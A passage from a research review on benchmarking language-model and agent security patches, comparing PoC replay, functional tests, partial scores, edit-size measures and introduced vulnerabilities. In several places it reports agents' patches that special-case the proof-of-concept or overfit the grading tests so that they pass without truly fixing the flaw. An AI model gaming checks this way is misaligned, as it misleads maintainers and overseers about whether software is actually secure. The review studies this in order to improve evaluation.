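A language model can make the comparison instead. Wei and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the official patch alongside patches written by three models, and asked whether each was a valid fix. The verdicts matched the test results in 76% to 81% of cases. The researchers seem too generous in considering this good enough where an approximate answer will do, because most of the patches failed the tests, and a judge that rejected every patch would have matched the results about as often. GPT-4.1 accepted 32 of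 its own patches, but judging from the published figures, only about half of those passed the tests.

One judge approved a patch for CVE-2019-19499 in Grafana, a program that displays data on dashboards, because the patch assembled the database connection details more safely. But the patch used a package that the file did not import, so the program no longer compiled.

### Replaying the known attack

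Replaying a proof-of-concept (PoC) attack gives direct evidence about the program's behaviour. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this as its only criterion. The researchers ran each PoC on an unpatched and a patched copy of the program, and counted a repair if the attack worked only on the unpatched copy. Working PoCs were hard to find. The researchers started with 448 CVEs in Python projects, found executable attack code online for 109, and included 23 flaws in the final benchmark.

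Each of 12 models received 23 vulnerable files and had to find the flaw in each without a description, then write a diff. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired five (21.7%), and the average was about 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vulnerable code in 14 of its 18 failures and wrote a faulty patch in the other four. The low scores therefore largely reflect the models' failure to find the flaws. DeepSeek V3 reported no vulnerability in 20 of the files and repaired the other three, in which the program loaded configuration files with an unsafe function.

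Wang and colleagues then ran some of the models in SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model explore and edit code in several steps. With the scaffold, DeepSeek V3 repaired six flaws (26.1%), more than any model had without it. It missed fewer flaws and tended to filter dangerous input, which stopped the PoCs but may not have fixed the underlying defect. The benchmark had no functional tests, so deleting the vulnerable feature would also have counted as a repair.

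*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns of this problem and of patches that check for the PoC and handle it as a special case. The paper considers a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That is true if the team then closes the report, but if attackers are already using the PoC, even a crude patch can give the team time to write a better one. The paper's stronger argument is that developers increasingly train models on agents' successful attempts, so each bad patch that passes trains the next model to write more like it.

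Functional tests catch some of these patches. Wei and colleagues built test environments for 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, with an exploit test and unit tests for each. Ten models and three agents received the vulnerable functions and a description of the flaw, and had one attempt. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repairing 53 flaws (23.0%). The table adds up the results of all 13 systems.

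| Language | Patches that stopped the attack | Also passed the unit tests | Failed a unit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 234 | 225 | 4% |
| JavaScript | 292 | 247 | 15% |
| Python | 112 | 85 | 24% |
| **Total** | **638** | **557** | **13%** |

The difference between languages may be partly due to Go's compiler, which rejects many broken programs before any test runs. A replay alone is less reliable for Python and JavaScript, the two languages here that matter most for web applications.

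Wei and colleagues also let the models see the test results and try again. After ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro had repaired 134 flaws, up from 52. But they used the same tests for the feedback and the final grade, so some of the gain may come from patches that fit the tests too closely.

In *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for such patches by hand. Their benchmark has 100 flaws from 60 Python projects. Each flaw comes with the project's functional tests and an exploit test that the developers added with their own fix. Two of the researchers read every patch that passed both kinds of test and called it correct if it was equivalent to the developers' fix. Every system received the line numbers that the developers' fix had changed. All except GPT-4o ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

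| System | Stopped the attack | Also passed functional tests | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (agent) | 51 | 43 | 41 |
| Trae Agent (agent) | 33 | 30 | 29 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one response | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| APPATCH (repair tool) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, one response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **119** | **104** | **98** |

Of the 119 patches that stopped the attack, 98 (82%) were correct. Fifteen failed a functional test, although Bui and colleagues suspect that some of these were good patches that failed because the test was fragile. The other six passed all the tests but did not handle some conditions that the developers' patch handles.

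Of the 97 agent patches that passed both the exploit test and the functional tests, 92 were correct, even though the agents could run the exploit test while they worked and might have written patches that did little more than pass it. With these models, passing good exploit and functional tests was a fairly reliable sign that a patch was correct. Access to the tests also probably explains most of why OpenHands produced 41 correct repairs while the same model produced four when limited to a single response.

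### What a partial score means

Most studies count a patch as a success or a failure. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) proposes a Security Repair Score that gives partial credit. Al-Maamari asked a version of Google's Gemini Flash to write five patches for each of 64 flaws in Java programs, and evaluated 319 of the patches. The prompt named the type of flaw and included the vulnerable code.

| Result | Patches | Share |
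|---|---|---|
| Passed the exploit test and all functional tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Failed the exploit test only | 33 | 10.3% |
| Failed functional tests only | 1 | 0.3% |
| Failed both | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

Al-Maamari calls the 24.8% fully correct, but nobody reviewed them by hand, so they are only plausible.

The 33 patches that failed only the exploit test are the most dangerous, because a project that runs only functional tests would accept them. They were especially common among patches for permission flaws, at seven of 20. Five of the 30 patches for cross-site scripting passed every test.

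The score for each patch is

Score = *C* × (0.5 · *S* + 0.5 · *F*),

where *C* is 1 if the program compiles and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the number of functional tests passed, divided by the number that the human patch passes. The security part is

*S* = *P* × (1 − min(*W*_after / max(*W*_before, 1), 1)),

where *P* is 1 if the patch passes the exploit test and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the number of warnings from the static analyser Semgrep before and after the patch. Four invented patches show how the formula behaves.

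| Patch (all compile) | Stops the attack | Warnings before → after | Functional tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | No | 1 → 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Removes the flaw, but an unrelated warning remains | Yes | 1 → 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Disables a feature | Yes | 1 → 0 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Removes the flaw and the warning | Yes | 1 → 0 | 100% | 1.0 |

A patch can therefore score 0.5 without having any effect. The average in the study was 0.542, only slightly better than the score for leaving the code alone. A partial score can show that a patch compiles and preserves most of the tested behaviour, but a reader needs the separate results to know whether the attack still works.

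Almost no patches scored between 0.8 and 1. Al-Maamari concludes that security repair is an all-or-nothing ability and that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help. But the exploit test has only two outcomes, so the score cannot show how close a failed patch came to working. Experiments with repeated attempts, such as Cheng's study of the course platform and the feedback rounds on *PATCHEVAL*, suggest that refinement can help.

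The figure for patches that failed both kinds of test may also make the patches look worse than they were. Half of all the patches passed at least 99.9% of the functional tests, so many that counted as breaking the program may have failed only one test. That test may even have been the exploit test, if the functional suite included it.

### Variants and incomplete fixes

A well-known incomplete fix was in PyYAML, a Python library that reads YAML configuration files. Its maintainers patched CVE-2020-1747 in 2020, but attackers could still use the library to run their own code. The remaining flaw was recorded separately as CVE-2020-14343. Wang and colleagues cite this case and similar ones in the image library Pillow and the web framework Django.

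PyYAML's first fix would presumably have blocked the reported PoC, so a benchmark that replayed only that PoC would have accepted the fix. If a model had written an equivalent patch before anyone found the second flaw, reviewers who compared it with the developers' patch, as in *Vul4Py*, would also have called it correct.

SlicePatch looks for such gaps by trying many variants of the attack, but these usually enter the application the same way as the PoC. In the clerk's application, a fuzzer could try thousands of hostile surnames on the search page and still miss that the nightly report reads stored surnames from the database and passes them to the same unsafe function.

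Garg and Degiovanni varied the vulnerable code instead of the attack. They asked 14 older models to repair 15 real flaws in Java programs and 41 artificial variants, which earlier researchers had created by altering the fixed code until the same exploit tests failed. Together, the models repaired eight of the real flaws (53%) but only ten of the artificial ones (24%). One explanation is that the models had memorized the published fixes for the real flaws.

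The sample exaggerates the difference, however, because 17 of the artificial flaws come from two real ones, which no model could repair in their original form either. Without these two families, the models repaired eight of 13 real flaws (62%) and ten of 24 artificial ones (42%). The remaining gap is much smaller, and there are too few flaws to say much about its cause.

### Cause and consequence

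Vulnerability reports often mix up what is wrong in the code with what an attacker can do. *Not Just Any Example* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the defect, the security requirement it violates and the consequence. In the clerk's search, the defect is that the application pastes the surname into a command. The requirement is that a surname must never act as an instruction. The consequence is that an attacker can see every customer.

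A patch that limits the page to 50 results reduces the harm but leaves the flaw in place. It would pass an exploit test that checks whether the page lists every customer, but an attacker could still read the list 50 names at a time or use the flaw to delete the table.

Sometimes a flaw has causes in more than one place. Garg and Degiovanni describe CVE-2017-5662 in Apache Batik, a vector graphics library, where a malicious image file could make the program read private files from the server. A full repair had to turn off a feature of the file reader and upgrade Batik, because some older versions ignored the new setting. Most models changed the setting but not the version, and none did both. They had seen only the vulnerable function, and the version number was in another file. The exploit test caught the incomplete repairs because the attack still succeeded.

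Tests can show that the cause of a flaw remains, but they cannot prove that it is gone, because a proof must cover every possible input. Such a proof is easy when the fix is a parameterised query. It is much harder when the fix is a permission check that depends on several functions, and evaluators usually have to read the code.

Even with such a proof, the patch may be wrong. Suppose a programmer replaces the surname with a placeholder but leaves the quotation marks around it, so that the condition reads `surname = '?'`. The database treats the question mark as ordinary text and never uses the surname that the clerk typed. This prevents injection, but the clerk can no longer find customers by surname.

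### Showing a model what must hold

If a patch has to restore a security requirement, telling the model what the requirement is should help. The studies so far test this only indirectly. When *PATCHEVAL* removed the description of the flaw, its type and an example of a similar repair, each of the ten models made 12 to 23 fewer repairs. GPT-4.1 fell from 43 repairs to 22. *VulnRepairEval* added only the name of the flaw's type, which made little consistent difference. A label such as "command injection" gives a model much less information than a description of what goes wrong in a particular program.

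Liu, Huang and colleagues tested whether models can infer the requirement from past repairs, using only C and C++ programs. For each new flaw, they chose three examples from thousands of past patches, either because the code changes were similar or because the repairs were typical for the requirement involved, such as keeping memory accesses within bounds. Four models then tried to repair 291 flaws. The prompt contained the vulnerable functions and the examples, but not the requirement or a description of the flaw.

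The table shows the average share of flaws that a model repaired at least once in three attempts. In the main experiment, the researchers chose the examples using the developers' fix, which doesn't exist yet when a flaw is new. They therefore repeated the selection using a draft fix written by the model, though the model still had hints about where the developers had changed the code.

| Examples in the prompt | Chosen with the developers' fix | Chosen with the model's draft |
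|---|---|---|
| Similar code changes | 49.2% | 41.6% |
| Typical repairs for the requirement | 48.5% | 43.2% |

The average was 37.9% without examples and 36.9% with random examples. Choosing examples by requirement added 10.6 percentage points over no examples in the ideal case, but only 5.3 in the more realistic one. When reviewers screened the examples for the same repair method, the score reached 56.9%, so better selection could still help a good deal.

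One of the flaws was in a Linux network driver that filled in two fields of a record and then copied the whole record to the user, including leftover memory in a third field. When the small model GLM-4.5-Air was given random examples, it added an irrelevant check and did not fix the leak. It fixed the flaw by clearing the whole record first when it was given examples of programs that do this before sending a record.

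These percentages are less certain than test results because GPT-6 Luna graded the patches by reading the source code, and the researchers did not compile or run them. GPT-6 Luna was also one of the four models under test. A person reviewed 60 patches that it had accepted and found that 55 blocked the dangerous path, but only 38 clearly preserved legitimate behaviour as well. For most of the others, the reviewer needed to see more code to decide.

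The results may not carry over to web applications either. Only 0.8% of the 3,816 patches in the main collection separate data from instructions, which is the usual repair for SQL injection. Over half add a check that rejects bad input. A similar collection of web patches could be useful, especially for permission checks, but its examples would have to come from applications with comparable rules.

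### Old scores and new ones

Several of the best-known benchmarks, including *VulnRepairEval*, *PATCHEVAL* and *CVE-Bench*, reported success rates just above 20% in 2025. *CVE-Bench* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) collected 509 flaws in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP and tested SWE-agent with GPT-4. When given the function to change, the agent repaired 21.2% of the Python flaws, 17.8% of the JavaScript flaws and 16.3% of the PHP flaws. When given only a description of the flaw, it repaired 14.1% of those in Python.

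The models behind these figures are now well out of date. In Liu, He and colleagues' 2026 study of missing permission checks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 79% of the flaws. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, concludes that by November 2026 agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. It rates patches from publicly available models as capable and those from partner-only models as expert.

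The survey also reports that agents have checked their own patches since October 2025. Google's CodeMender and a system from the security company AISLE each tested whether a patch removed the root cause without breaking anything, and forwarded only the patches that did. This account relies on the developers' own descriptions. Newer benchmarks such as *PatchBench* (2026) are also designed for agents.

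The difference between 21% and 79% is not a reliable measure of the rate of progress, because repair rates also depend on the flaws tested and the help a model gets. GPT-5 repaired 95% of the web flaws in the *SlicePatch* study, with the help of a working attack and repeated tests. The newer GPT-6 Luna repaired about 49% of the C and C++ flaws in Liu, Huang and colleagues' study, where it had three attempts but no examples, tools or description of the flaw.

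## Changes beyond the flaw

A patch that removes a flaw can still damage the rest of the program. Collateral change is any edit or change in behaviour that was not needed to remove the flaw. A patch may edit lines unnecessarily, alter legitimate behaviour or introduce a new vulnerability. Each can happen without the other two, as a slightly larger version of the clerk's customer search shows.

Suppose several shops share the application, and clerks may see only their own shop's customers. The server takes the shop's number from the clerk's session and the surname from the search form. The Python code already uses a placeholder for the shop, but it pastes in the surname:

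```python
def search(request, session, db):
    surname = request.form["surname"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE shop = ? AND surname = '" + surname + "'"
    rows = db.execute(query, [session["shop"]])
    return show_customers(rows)
```

A good patch changes two lines and leaves the other three alone:

```python
def search(request, session, db):
    surname = request.form["surname"]
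    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE shop = ? AND surname = ?"
    rows = db.execute(query, [session["shop"], surname])
    return show_customers(rows)
```

The table compares this patch with three variations on it. All four remove the SQL injection.

| Patch | Lines changed | Lines edited without need | Legitimate behaviour altered | New vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch above | 2 | No | No | No |
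| Also renames `rows` to `matches` and adds a 20-line comment | 23 | Yes | No | No |
| Passes `surname.title()` instead of `surname` | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Takes the shop from `request.form["shop"]` instead of `session["shop"]` | 2 | No | No | Yes |

The 23-line patch wastes a reviewer's time but does no other harm. Adding Python's `title()` to a name search, however, can break the search. The function capitalises the first letter of each word and puts the rest in lower case, so it leaves Smith and O'Brien unchanged but turns McDonald into Mcdonald, which a case-sensitive database won't match to the stored name.

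The last patch changes the same two lines as the good one, but it is the worst because it replaces the injection flaw with broken access control. If the search page sends the clerk's own shop number in a hidden field, every ordinary search works as before, but a clerk can edit that field before sending the form and see another shop's customers.

### How the form of the answer affects the rest of the file

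The format of a model's patch determines how much of the file it can disturb. In the simplest format, the model outputs the whole file and the software replaces the old copy. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) chose this format in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* because diffs from a model working alone often failed to apply. But the model then has to reproduce every line that should stay the same. If it drops a comment or alters a setting hundreds of lines from the flaw, that change becomes part of the patch.

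If the model returns only one function, the software leaves the rest of the file unchanged, but a repair sometimes needs a change there too. According to *SWE-Tester* (2026), formats that can only insert or replace functions cannot edit imports or global constants. For example, a repaired function that calls a new sanitising library will not run without the import.

A third option is for the model to quote the text to be replaced and then give the replacement, as Copilot Autofix does with its "before" and "after" blocks. This can express any edit, but the quoted text may occur more than once. If the clerk's file also had a supplier search with an identical `db.execute` line, the software might edit the wrong function. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports a test in which every edit was correct, so that only the format could cause errors. Search-and-replace produced the right file in 81% to 94%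 of cases, depending on the collection of edits. All 11 failures occurred because the quoted text matched several places.

Diffs avoided this problem because they include line numbers, but they needed 17% to 64% more tokens than the paper's own format. They also contain unchanged lines for context, and in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a diff-like format with such lines made models less accurate. Search-and-replace was more accurate in the same experiments, but it could fail if the source code contained the markers that separate the old text from the new.

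A diff that fails to apply uses up an attempt but leaves the file unchanged, while an edit in the wrong place may go unnoticed. With any format, the model can still change more than it needs to within the text it rewrites.

### Measuring unnecessary edits

The simplest measure of a patch's size is the share of the program's lines that it changes. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio but acknowledges that changing one line out of three gives the same result as changing ten out of 30, though ten lines are more work to maintain. The ratio also does not distinguish necessary edits from unnecessary ones.

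To make that distinction, researchers need to know the smallest correct repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, created bugs for which they knew it. They took 400 short Python functions, made one or two small changes to each, such as reversing a comparison, and confirmed that the tests now failed. Undoing those changes is the smallest repair. The researchers then calculated

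Excess edit distance = *d*(model's version, broken version) − *d*(correct version, broken version),

where *d* is the Levenshtein distance between two versions, counted in tokens instead of characters and divided by the length of the longer version. A score of 0 means that the model's edit was no larger than necessary. They also measured added cognitive complexity, a score for branches and nesting that make code harder to follow. Three experienced programmers compared pairs of patches, and in 94.8% of the cases with a clear majority, they found the patch with the lower excess distance easier to review.

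Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, count lines instead. In simplified form, their two measures are:

- **Edit precision:** the number of necessary lines in successful repairs, divided by all the lines that the model edited.
- **Bug recall:** the number of bugs repaired, divided by the number of bugs in the program.

The full version of edit precision allows an extra line or two per bug. In the clerk's search, the 23-line patch has a precision of 2/23, or 9%, if comments count. Excess edit distance ignores comments, so it would count only the renamed variable. Neither measure detects the dangerous patch, which trusts the form's shop number. If the tests only search for Smith, that patch has a precision of 100%.

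On both measures, strong models often edit too much. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and other code that none of the tests required. Among the models that reliably repaired this function, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt reduced the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, the distance fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, because its edits were already small.

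Chai and colleagues asked for minimal edits in their main experiments, but large differences remained. The table shows some of their results on 484 programs, 228 of them based on code from real repositories.

| Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
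| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.5 would score about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on a benchmark that only ran the tests, but GPT-5.5's patches contained many more unnecessary or unsuccessful edits. Repeated attempts did not reduce these edits. On a separate set of single-line bugs, feedback from tests raised the pass rate but not the precision, and even the agent Claude Code reached only about 50% precision. Testing and retrying therefore makes agents better at repair but does little to keep their patches small.

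Unneeded edits often change what the program does. Zhu and colleagues classified 530 repairs that passed the tests but made very large unnecessary edits. In 64.2% of them, the model added broad validation or fallbacks, in 63.2% it solved the task again in a different way, and in 34.7% it changed the function's outputs or side effects. In Chai and colleagues' sample of patches that failed the tests despite some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every original bug but introduced new errors.

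Training can make models more restrained. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of −0.2 for a failed repair and

0.1 − excess edit distance

for a successful one. On types of bug that were not in its training, the model repaired 78.2%, with an average excess of 0.050. A reward for correctness alone gave 73.5% and 0.189. Under this formula, however, a successful repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one. That would be a poor rule for security flaws, since a bulky patch that stops an attack is much better than a neat one that does not.

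None of these studies measures security patches. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that 1Password, a password-manager company, judged 26% of more than 6,000 AI-written security patches to be complete fixes without side effects. That figure does not measure the size of the edits.

The measures would also be harder to apply to real vulnerabilities, because nobody knows the smallest correct repair in advance. The maintainers' patch is the obvious substitute, but it can make useful edits look unnecessary. For example, the models' useful extra check on `forceDelete` would have lowered their precision when measured against the official Apache InLong patch. Chai and colleagues also inspected patches that passed the tests with imperfect precision, and found that 1.9% of them fixed genuine bugs that the reference solution left unfixed.

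### What existing tests miss

Edit size is at best an indirect sign of changed behaviour, which a test can detect directly. But programmers usually wrote the existing tests before they knew about the flaw, so those tests may not cover the inputs closest to it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* proposes also using the developer's test, which the maintainers added with their own fix. This test often specifies how the program should handle legitimate inputs that resemble the attack.

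The paper's main example is PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of the values between two endpoints. The bug was in the C code of PHP's interpreter. The function decided whether to treat the endpoints as text by doing arithmetic on PHP's internal numeric codes for data types. When one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an empty array, the arithmetic gave the wrong answer. PHP then tried to read a non-text value as text and crashed.

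The maintainers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch would raise an error just before the unsafe read unless both endpoints were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's old tests. But PHP is supposed to accept the number 9.9 together with the text "0", converting the text to a number. The defensive patch rejects this valid input, much as the owner-only invoice check locks out the accountants. The developer's test requires the exact list PHP should produce, so only the maintainers' patch passes.

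The researchers then gave 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects to an agent called OpenCode, running on three Claude models. Some of the Go projects are web frameworks, but most of the results are only indirect evidence about web applications.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developer's test | PoC-stopping patches that failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
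| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Of the 112 patches from Claude Opus 4.7, 101 stopped the PoC, but 33 of those failed the last stage, which reruns the existing tests alongside the developer's new ones. Only six of the 112 had failed the existing tests earlier, so at least 27 of the 33 passed every existing test but failed when the developer's tests were added.

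Some of those 27 patches may still be good, because a valid alternative can fail a test written for the maintainers' design. For example, if the maintainers of the clerk's application wrote a test that checks for the message "No customers found" after someone enters a hostile surname, a patch that safely displays an empty table would fail.

The researchers reply that the tests come from the maintainers and so reflect the maintainers' idea of correct behaviour, not their own. They excluded bugs for which the maintainers had added no meaningful test. They accept that some tests may be too narrow, and recommend treating the pass rate as a lower limit on the share of good patches. This only partly answers the objection, because the pass rate counts all failures equally. The `range()` test checks behaviour that PHP programmers rely on, while a test for the wording of a message checks a detail,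 and someone has to read the failed patches to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The pass rate is also not a strict lower limit, because a patch can pass the developer's test and still be wrong.

Even an equivalent fix can fail because of the test software. In the Go web framework Fiber, Claude Code wrote a correct patch and expanded an existing test to cover it. The developers had rewritten the same test, so the software could not insert their version and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected about 32% of the cases in one complete run. The software now restores the original test files before it adds the developers' test.

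### New vulnerabilities

Functional tests, old or new, seldom check for security flaws that the patch itself introduces. Sajadi and colleagues report that a standalone language model introduces about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as developers do. They used SWE-bench, a collection of problem reports from Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the developers' solution. The reports mostly concern ordinary bugs and feature requests, not security.

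For each of 21,294 reports, Meta's Llama 3.3 received the description and the files the developers had changed, and rewrote those files in full. Three static analysers (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) scanned the code before and after each patch. A new vulnerability counted only if at least two tools reported it in the same file.

In the study's first version, this method gave 185 new vulnerabilities for Llama 3.3 and 20 for the developers, a ratio of about 9. In the current version, the developers' total before manual checking is 17. The researchers inspected all the candidates by hand and confirmed 135 for Llama 3.3 and 12 for the developers, which raises the ratio to about 11. Both rates are low, with confirmed vulnerabilities introduced in 0.6% of Llama 3.3's patches and 0.06% of the developers'.

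The requirement that two tools agree may have exaggerated the difference. Before this filter, the paper reports 1,440 alerts for Llama 3.3 and 1,398 for the developers, although its separate figures for the three tools add up to 1,768 and 1,105. On either count, the totals were much closer than nine to one. Semgrep raised 323 alerts on Llama 3.3's patches and only nine on the developers', so a problem that another tool found in a developer's patch had little chance of being confirmed. When the researchers inspected 60 of the discarded alerts, they found six that pointed to new insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. This sample is too small to correct the nine-to-one ratio, but it suggests treating that ratio with caution.

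The comparison also favours the developers because their patches had been through each project's normal process before acceptance, while Llama 3.3's went straight to the analysers. Llama 3.3 is also an older model, from 2024. On a subset of 2,294 reports, it introduced nine confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with three for the newer GPT-5.4 nano and two for the developers. The nine-fold figure therefore comes from one old model under one set of conditions, and is a poor estimate for current systems.

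In the same subset, the agent OpenHands, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, introduced 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with four for SWE-agent, three for AutoCodeRover and two for HoneyComb. Three reports accounted for 35 of the 44, and for one of those reports OpenHands produced a diff of more than 500,000 lines.

One of OpenHands' patches was for a bug in the web framework Django that put a sorting instruction among a database query's conditions, making the query invalid. Django's developers fixed it by removing the instruction before Django built the condition. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer, losing the protection it provides automatically, and assembled the SQL itself. The patch used placeholders for the values but pasted the column names directly into the query, which Sajadi and colleagues classify as a new SQL injection flaw. An attacker would need some control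 over the column names, which programmers usually write themselves, so the flaw may be hard to exploit.

Vulnerable patches tended to change more files. For Llama 3.3, they changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. They contained fewer lines (1,740 versus 2,218), but the model wrote out whole files, so these counts probably reflect file length more than the size of the edits.

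In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) expected programmers to produce more superficial repairs with a model's help, because of earlier evidence that models write insecure code. In their pilot study, eight doctoral students submitted 16 repairs with help from GPT-4o mini and 16 without. Two of the unassisted repairs passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and none of the assisted ones did. The sample is far too small to settle the question, and the researchers plan an experiment with 60 participants.

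In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for silent failures, patches that pass the available functional checks but are still insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o mini. In 85 tasks, the agent had to write a secure version of a short piece of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a real vulnerability.

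The agents produced 1,030 valid results. Bandit and a scoring formula, which looked for signs such as user input close to a dangerous operation, flagged 252 of the results that had passed the functional checks. After manual review, the researchers confirmed 170 silent failures:

| Type of failure | Number | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | 48.2% | Leaves the dangerous function call in place |
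| Introduction | 52 | 30.6% | Adds a vulnerability that the original code did not have |
| Inadequacy | 36 | 21.2% | Adds a defence that an attacker can get around |

In one case, an agent made unnecessary edits, renaming variables and adding a length check, but kept the vulnerable command, so the flaw remained. The patch still passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

The 52 introduced vulnerabilities make up 30.6% of the confirmed failures and 5% of all 1,030 results. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because the researchers chose later tasks to find more unclear or rare failures and reviewed only results that the automatic checks had flagged. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, so the study is more useful for the kinds of failure it found than for their frequency.

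Ten of the 52 introduced vulnerabilities were passwords, signing keys or similar secrets written directly into the code, often in login code that otherwise worked. Of the 52, 32 were in configuration, where a test of the repaired function may never reach them. Introduced vulnerabilities made up 35.7% of failures in systems that divide the work among several agents, compared with 20.0% for single agents. Some of these multi-agent systems generate extra configuration files and build scripts, which gives them more places to make a mistake. Most also had a reviewer agent, but it rarely caught the problem.

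## Why benchmark scores differ for the same system

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 97% or 59% on the same 213 flaws, depending on which tests its patches had to pass. Both figures come from *PatchBench*, a September 2026 benchmark of flaws in C and C++ programs. Scores also depend on the choice of flaws, the information in the prompt and the software around the model. *ContraFix* (2026), for example, describes a repair system that fixed 92.0% of the flaws in one benchmark and 73.8% in another.

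### From one attack to many inputs

For each flaw in *PatchBench*, the agent receives the program's source code, a proof of concept (PoC) that triggers the flaw, an error report from a tool such as AddressSanitizer, and commands to compile the program and rerun the PoC.

To test the patches, the researchers generated more inputs by fuzzing the unpatched program. For ten minutes, a directed fuzzer followed the PoC's path through the code and branched off at different points. An ordinary fuzzer then explored the program more widely for another ten minutes. The researchers ran every input on the unpatched program and on a copy with a hand-checked reference patch. Inputs that triggered the error only in the unpatched program became extra attacks. The directed fuzzer contributed a median of 33 attacks per flaw, and the ordinary one contributed 4. Inputs that caused no error in either copy served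 as legitimate inputs.

A patch had to meet four conditions:

- no attack triggers an error;
- no legitimate input triggers an error;
- the program's output on legitimate inputs matches that of the reference copy;
- every unit test that passes on the reference copy still passes.

The table shows eight of the 11 systems tested. "Preserved behaviour" covers the last three conditions.

| System | Stopped the PoC | Stopped every attack | Preserved behaviour | Met all four conditions |
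|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
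| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| **Average of all 11** | **83.1%** | **65.9%** | **63.4%** | **45.3%** |

On average, replaying only the PoC gives a score 1.83 times as high as running the full set of tests does. The factor varies by system, so dividing an older score by 1.83 would not correct it. The factor is 1.64 for Codex and 2.27 for OpenHands with GPT-5, which ranks fourth on the PoC alone and eighth on all four conditions.

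Comparing outputs is the most unusual check, and dropping it would raise the average score by 8.1 percentage points. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and judged that none properly fixed the flaw. Even among Codex patches that passed every check, a manual review found that 7.1% left part of the cause in place.

CVE-2022-1276 shows how a patch can stop a PoC without repairing the program. The flaw is in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language that compiles a program into simpler instructions before running it. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list, but a wrong number in one condition made it skip this step for some calls with exactly 15. The code that runs the instructions then treated the first argument as a list and read memory it should not have.

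The developers fixed the compiler. An agent instead added a check that the first argument is a list, just before the point where the program crashed. This stops the PoC, but other functions that read arguments have no such check. Also, if the first argument is a list, the patched program silently uses its contents in place of all 15 arguments.

### How the choice of flaws affects the gap

The mruby flaw comes from SEC-bench, an earlier collection of 300 C and C++ flaws. There, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. In 92 of the tasks, the developers fixed the flaw outside those functions, but 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks still changed a function on the stack.

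*PatchBench* includes only flaws that the developers fixed outside the crash stack. The researchers also compared *F*_c, the set of functions on that stack, with *F*_p, the functions that were active when the program first reached the code in need of repair. They kept a flaw only if

|*F*_p ∩ *F*_c| / |*F*_p ∪ *F*_c| ≤ 1/2,

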